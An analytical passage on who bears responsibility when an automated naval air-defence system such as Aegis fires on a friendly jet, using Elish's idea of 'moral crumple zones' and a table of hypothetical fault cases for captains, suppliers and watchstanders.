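Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

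One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when in fact the reactor was losing it. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water and had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble but chose not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

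Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known. Elish's evidence comes largely from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that operators can be blamed unfairly but not how often they are.

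Dividing responsibility among an Aegis watch depends on what each sailor's screen showed, what authority the sailor had, and how many seconds remained. A sailor who saw only an unidentified track approaching the ship at high speed did not see the error, even if another console showed that the track was a friendly jet.

The captain can become a crumple zone too. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, although autopilots now do much of the flying. Elish concludes that responsibility has stayed with the pilot even as control has spread. The same could be said of a captain, whose responsibility is "absolute" under Navy Regulations even though he or she cannot inspect the ship's software. But a captain has weeks to examine a doctrine statement, whereas the pilots of Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's examples, had little more than four minutes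 between the failure of their speed sensors and the crash.

### What the designers had already settled

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, and that brittle or opaque software is a design problem, not an operator problem. Its argument is mainly about machine learning, but it also applies to Aegis. Engineers decided how the screens would show a friendly reply and where to put the abort button long before the captain came aboard.

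The group wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exclusions for time-critical defensive systems. Aegis under missile attack would presumably be excluded. Five seconds might not help much, since the Carney's crew needed at least nine to judge and fire on a ballistic missile.

A captain cannot redesign the console but can find out in a simulator how little time the watch will have to correct a bad shot. If the watch cannot realistically correct one, the captain has to prevent it when approving the statement, which is a reason to choose narrower conditions and shorter activations. The console's design is therefore a good defense for the watch but only a partial one for the captain.

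The captain has a better defense when there was no reasonable alternative. Suppose the captain reported that the watch could not distinguish friendly jets from missiles with the equipment aboard, and commanders sent the ship into a saturation attack anyway. The captain might have to choose between endangering those jets and losing the ship. The commanders who created that choice would bear much of the fault, though the captain would still have to set sensible conditions for automatic fire.

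### Five ways to fire on the same jet

The premises of the captain's argument can be turned into questions about what anyone involved decided, what they knew or had a duty to find out, and what they could have changed while there was still time.

Assigning responsibility takes evidence. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Defense Department institute in Hawaii, says that an audit trail provides the evidence for holding a commander to account and does not absolve the commander. Annett and Giordano propose a continuous archive of what the system did, how it reached each decision and what its operators entered. The possible causes that Work lists for investigators to consider include faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, bad intelligence and hacking. He requires an investigation only when a weapon attacks noncombatants by mistake, but a mistaken attack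 on a friendly pilot should be investigated too.

In each case below, the ship fires automatically on the friendly fighter from the earlier example under an Auto-Special statement. The fighter is flying at 480 knots and 300 feet, and the ship's displays show no friendly reply from it. The captain is accountable in every case, and the table shows who is most likely to be at fault.

| Case | Who is at fault | For what | Record that would prove it |
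|---|---|---|---|
| Careless condition: friendly jets met the statement during the test, and the captain approved 450 knots anyway | The captain | Accepting a known danger without good reason | Test results, proof that the captain saw them, and the intelligence then available on missile speeds |
| Hidden equipment fault: the jet replied, but the computer lost the reply | The supplier, if it knew or should have known; otherwise perhaps nobody | Failing to find the fault or warn the ship | The supplier's dated fault reports and a raw recording of the jet's reply |
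| Known fault not reported: sailors knew that IFF was failing, but the captain did not | The sailors and supervisors who knew | Failing to report the fault or have the statement switched off | Maintenance and watch logs, and the captain's orders on what to report |
| Activation without need: the tactical action officer switched on the statement after a vague report | The tactical action officer | Activating it outside the terms of the delegation, or leaving it on | The written delegation, the time of activation and recordings of the reports that preceded it |
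| Silent watch: a sailor recognized the jet in time and said nothing | That sailor | Failing to call for the ship to hold fire | Timed recordings of the sailor's console and voice circuits |

Each of these judgments could change with a few more facts.

The captain might have had a good reason to approve a minimum speed of 450 knots. If intelligence had warned of a missile that flies at 500 knots, raising the minimum to 550 would have left the ship open to it. The doctrine statement would look the same whether or not the captain had considered this. *Meaningful human command* suggests that a directive should record the commander's goals and risk preferences, and should separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behavior the commander authorized. Even a two-line note explaining the 450 would help an investigator tell whether the captain had chosen it carefully.

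The captain could have accepted only part of the risk from the hidden fault. Suppose the captain reasonably believed the equipment lost one friendly reply in 100. If 20 friendly jets met the statement's other conditions during an activation, the captain would expect 0.2 of them to appear without a reply. If the equipment was really losing half of all replies, the expected number would be ten. Work's principle that people must own the uncertainty covers the 0.2, because any captain knows that transponders sometimes fail, but the captain never had the chance to accept or refuse the other 9.8.

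When sailors know about the fault and the captain does not, blame depends partly on the captain's orders and conduct. If the orders required an immediate report of any IFF failure, the sailors who stayed quiet broke a clear rule. If the captain never asked about the equipment, or lost his or her temper with people who brought bad news, the captain bears some of the blame. The Gettysburg's investigators took a similar view when they held that its captain had been able to understand and mitigate his ship's problems. Under Work's principles, a commander who obtains evidence that a weapon may not be working as intended must act on it, and a captain should not be able to avoid that duty by discouraging people from reporting such evidence.

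If the tactical action officer activates a doctrine statement needlessly, responsibility depends on how the captain wrote the delegation. An order to activate the statement "when missiles threaten the ship" leaves nearly everything to the officer's judgment, and an investigator would struggle to show that the officer violated the order. If the order requires a confirmed launch report, the investigator can check whether the officer had one. The captain would therefore share the fault if the delegation was vague, but not if the officer ignored a clear one.

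The sailor who stayed silent is the most likely to become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, so an investigator should check the timing before assigning blame. Suppose it takes eight seconds to recognize the jet, three to speak, and four for someone to press the abort button and the missile to destroy itself. Those 15 seconds are too long if the missile reaches the jet in 13, as it would at 1,800 knots. If the missile takes 27 seconds, as it would at 600 knots, a warning from the sailor might have saved the pilot.

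Even a late warning could save the next aircraft, because the computer would also fire on a second jet with the same fault. As Hawley told Scharre, "The machine doesn't know it's making a mistake." The investigator should also find out why the sailor was silent. If the captain's orders allowed only two or three stations to call "hold fire", and the sailor was at another, the orders may have caused the silence.

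### The captain who never switched it on

Suppose four sea-skimming missiles appear while every doctrine statement is off, and the ship sinks. Leaving Auto-Special off was a decision too, even though no computer fired on a friend. Work's principles cover decisions to use a weapon but barely address decisions not to use one. *Meaningful human command* argues that commanders must take responsibility for inaction as well as action.

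The captain would not be at fault merely for leaving the statements off, since that is normal practice. If the crew had built and tested them and the tactical action officer had a written delegation, the officer could have activated Auto-Special when the missiles appeared, which would have taken perhaps five of the 81 seconds available. If the officer had the delegation and a clear warning but hesitated, the officer would bear most of the fault.

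The captain would be easier to fault for failing to delegate than for leaving the statements off, because delegating has no drawback on a quiet day and does not endanger friendly aircraft. Failing to write or test any statements would be worse, since the crew would have had nothing to activate. If a group commander had ordered the statements off to protect returning jets, that commander would have to justify the order, and the captain would have to explain why he or she followed it despite the duty to defend the ship.

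An investigator would want to know when the first warning arrived, how many missiles the watch had managed to engage by hand in drills, and which friendly aircraft were nearby. A log should record the captain's reason for leaving the statements off, but it may have sunk with the ship. So copies ashore and recordings from other ships on the data link could matter more here than in any of the cases involving the jet.

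Auto-Special might not have saved the ship. With enough data, investigators could run the recorded tracks through the statements the captain had approved. If two of the four missiles came from outside the sector those statements covered, the computer would not have fired at them, and the ship might have sunk anyway. The same replay could show whether the computer would have fired on any friendly jets in the area. If it would have hit two of them, the captain had a reason to hesitate, though perhaps not a good enough one.
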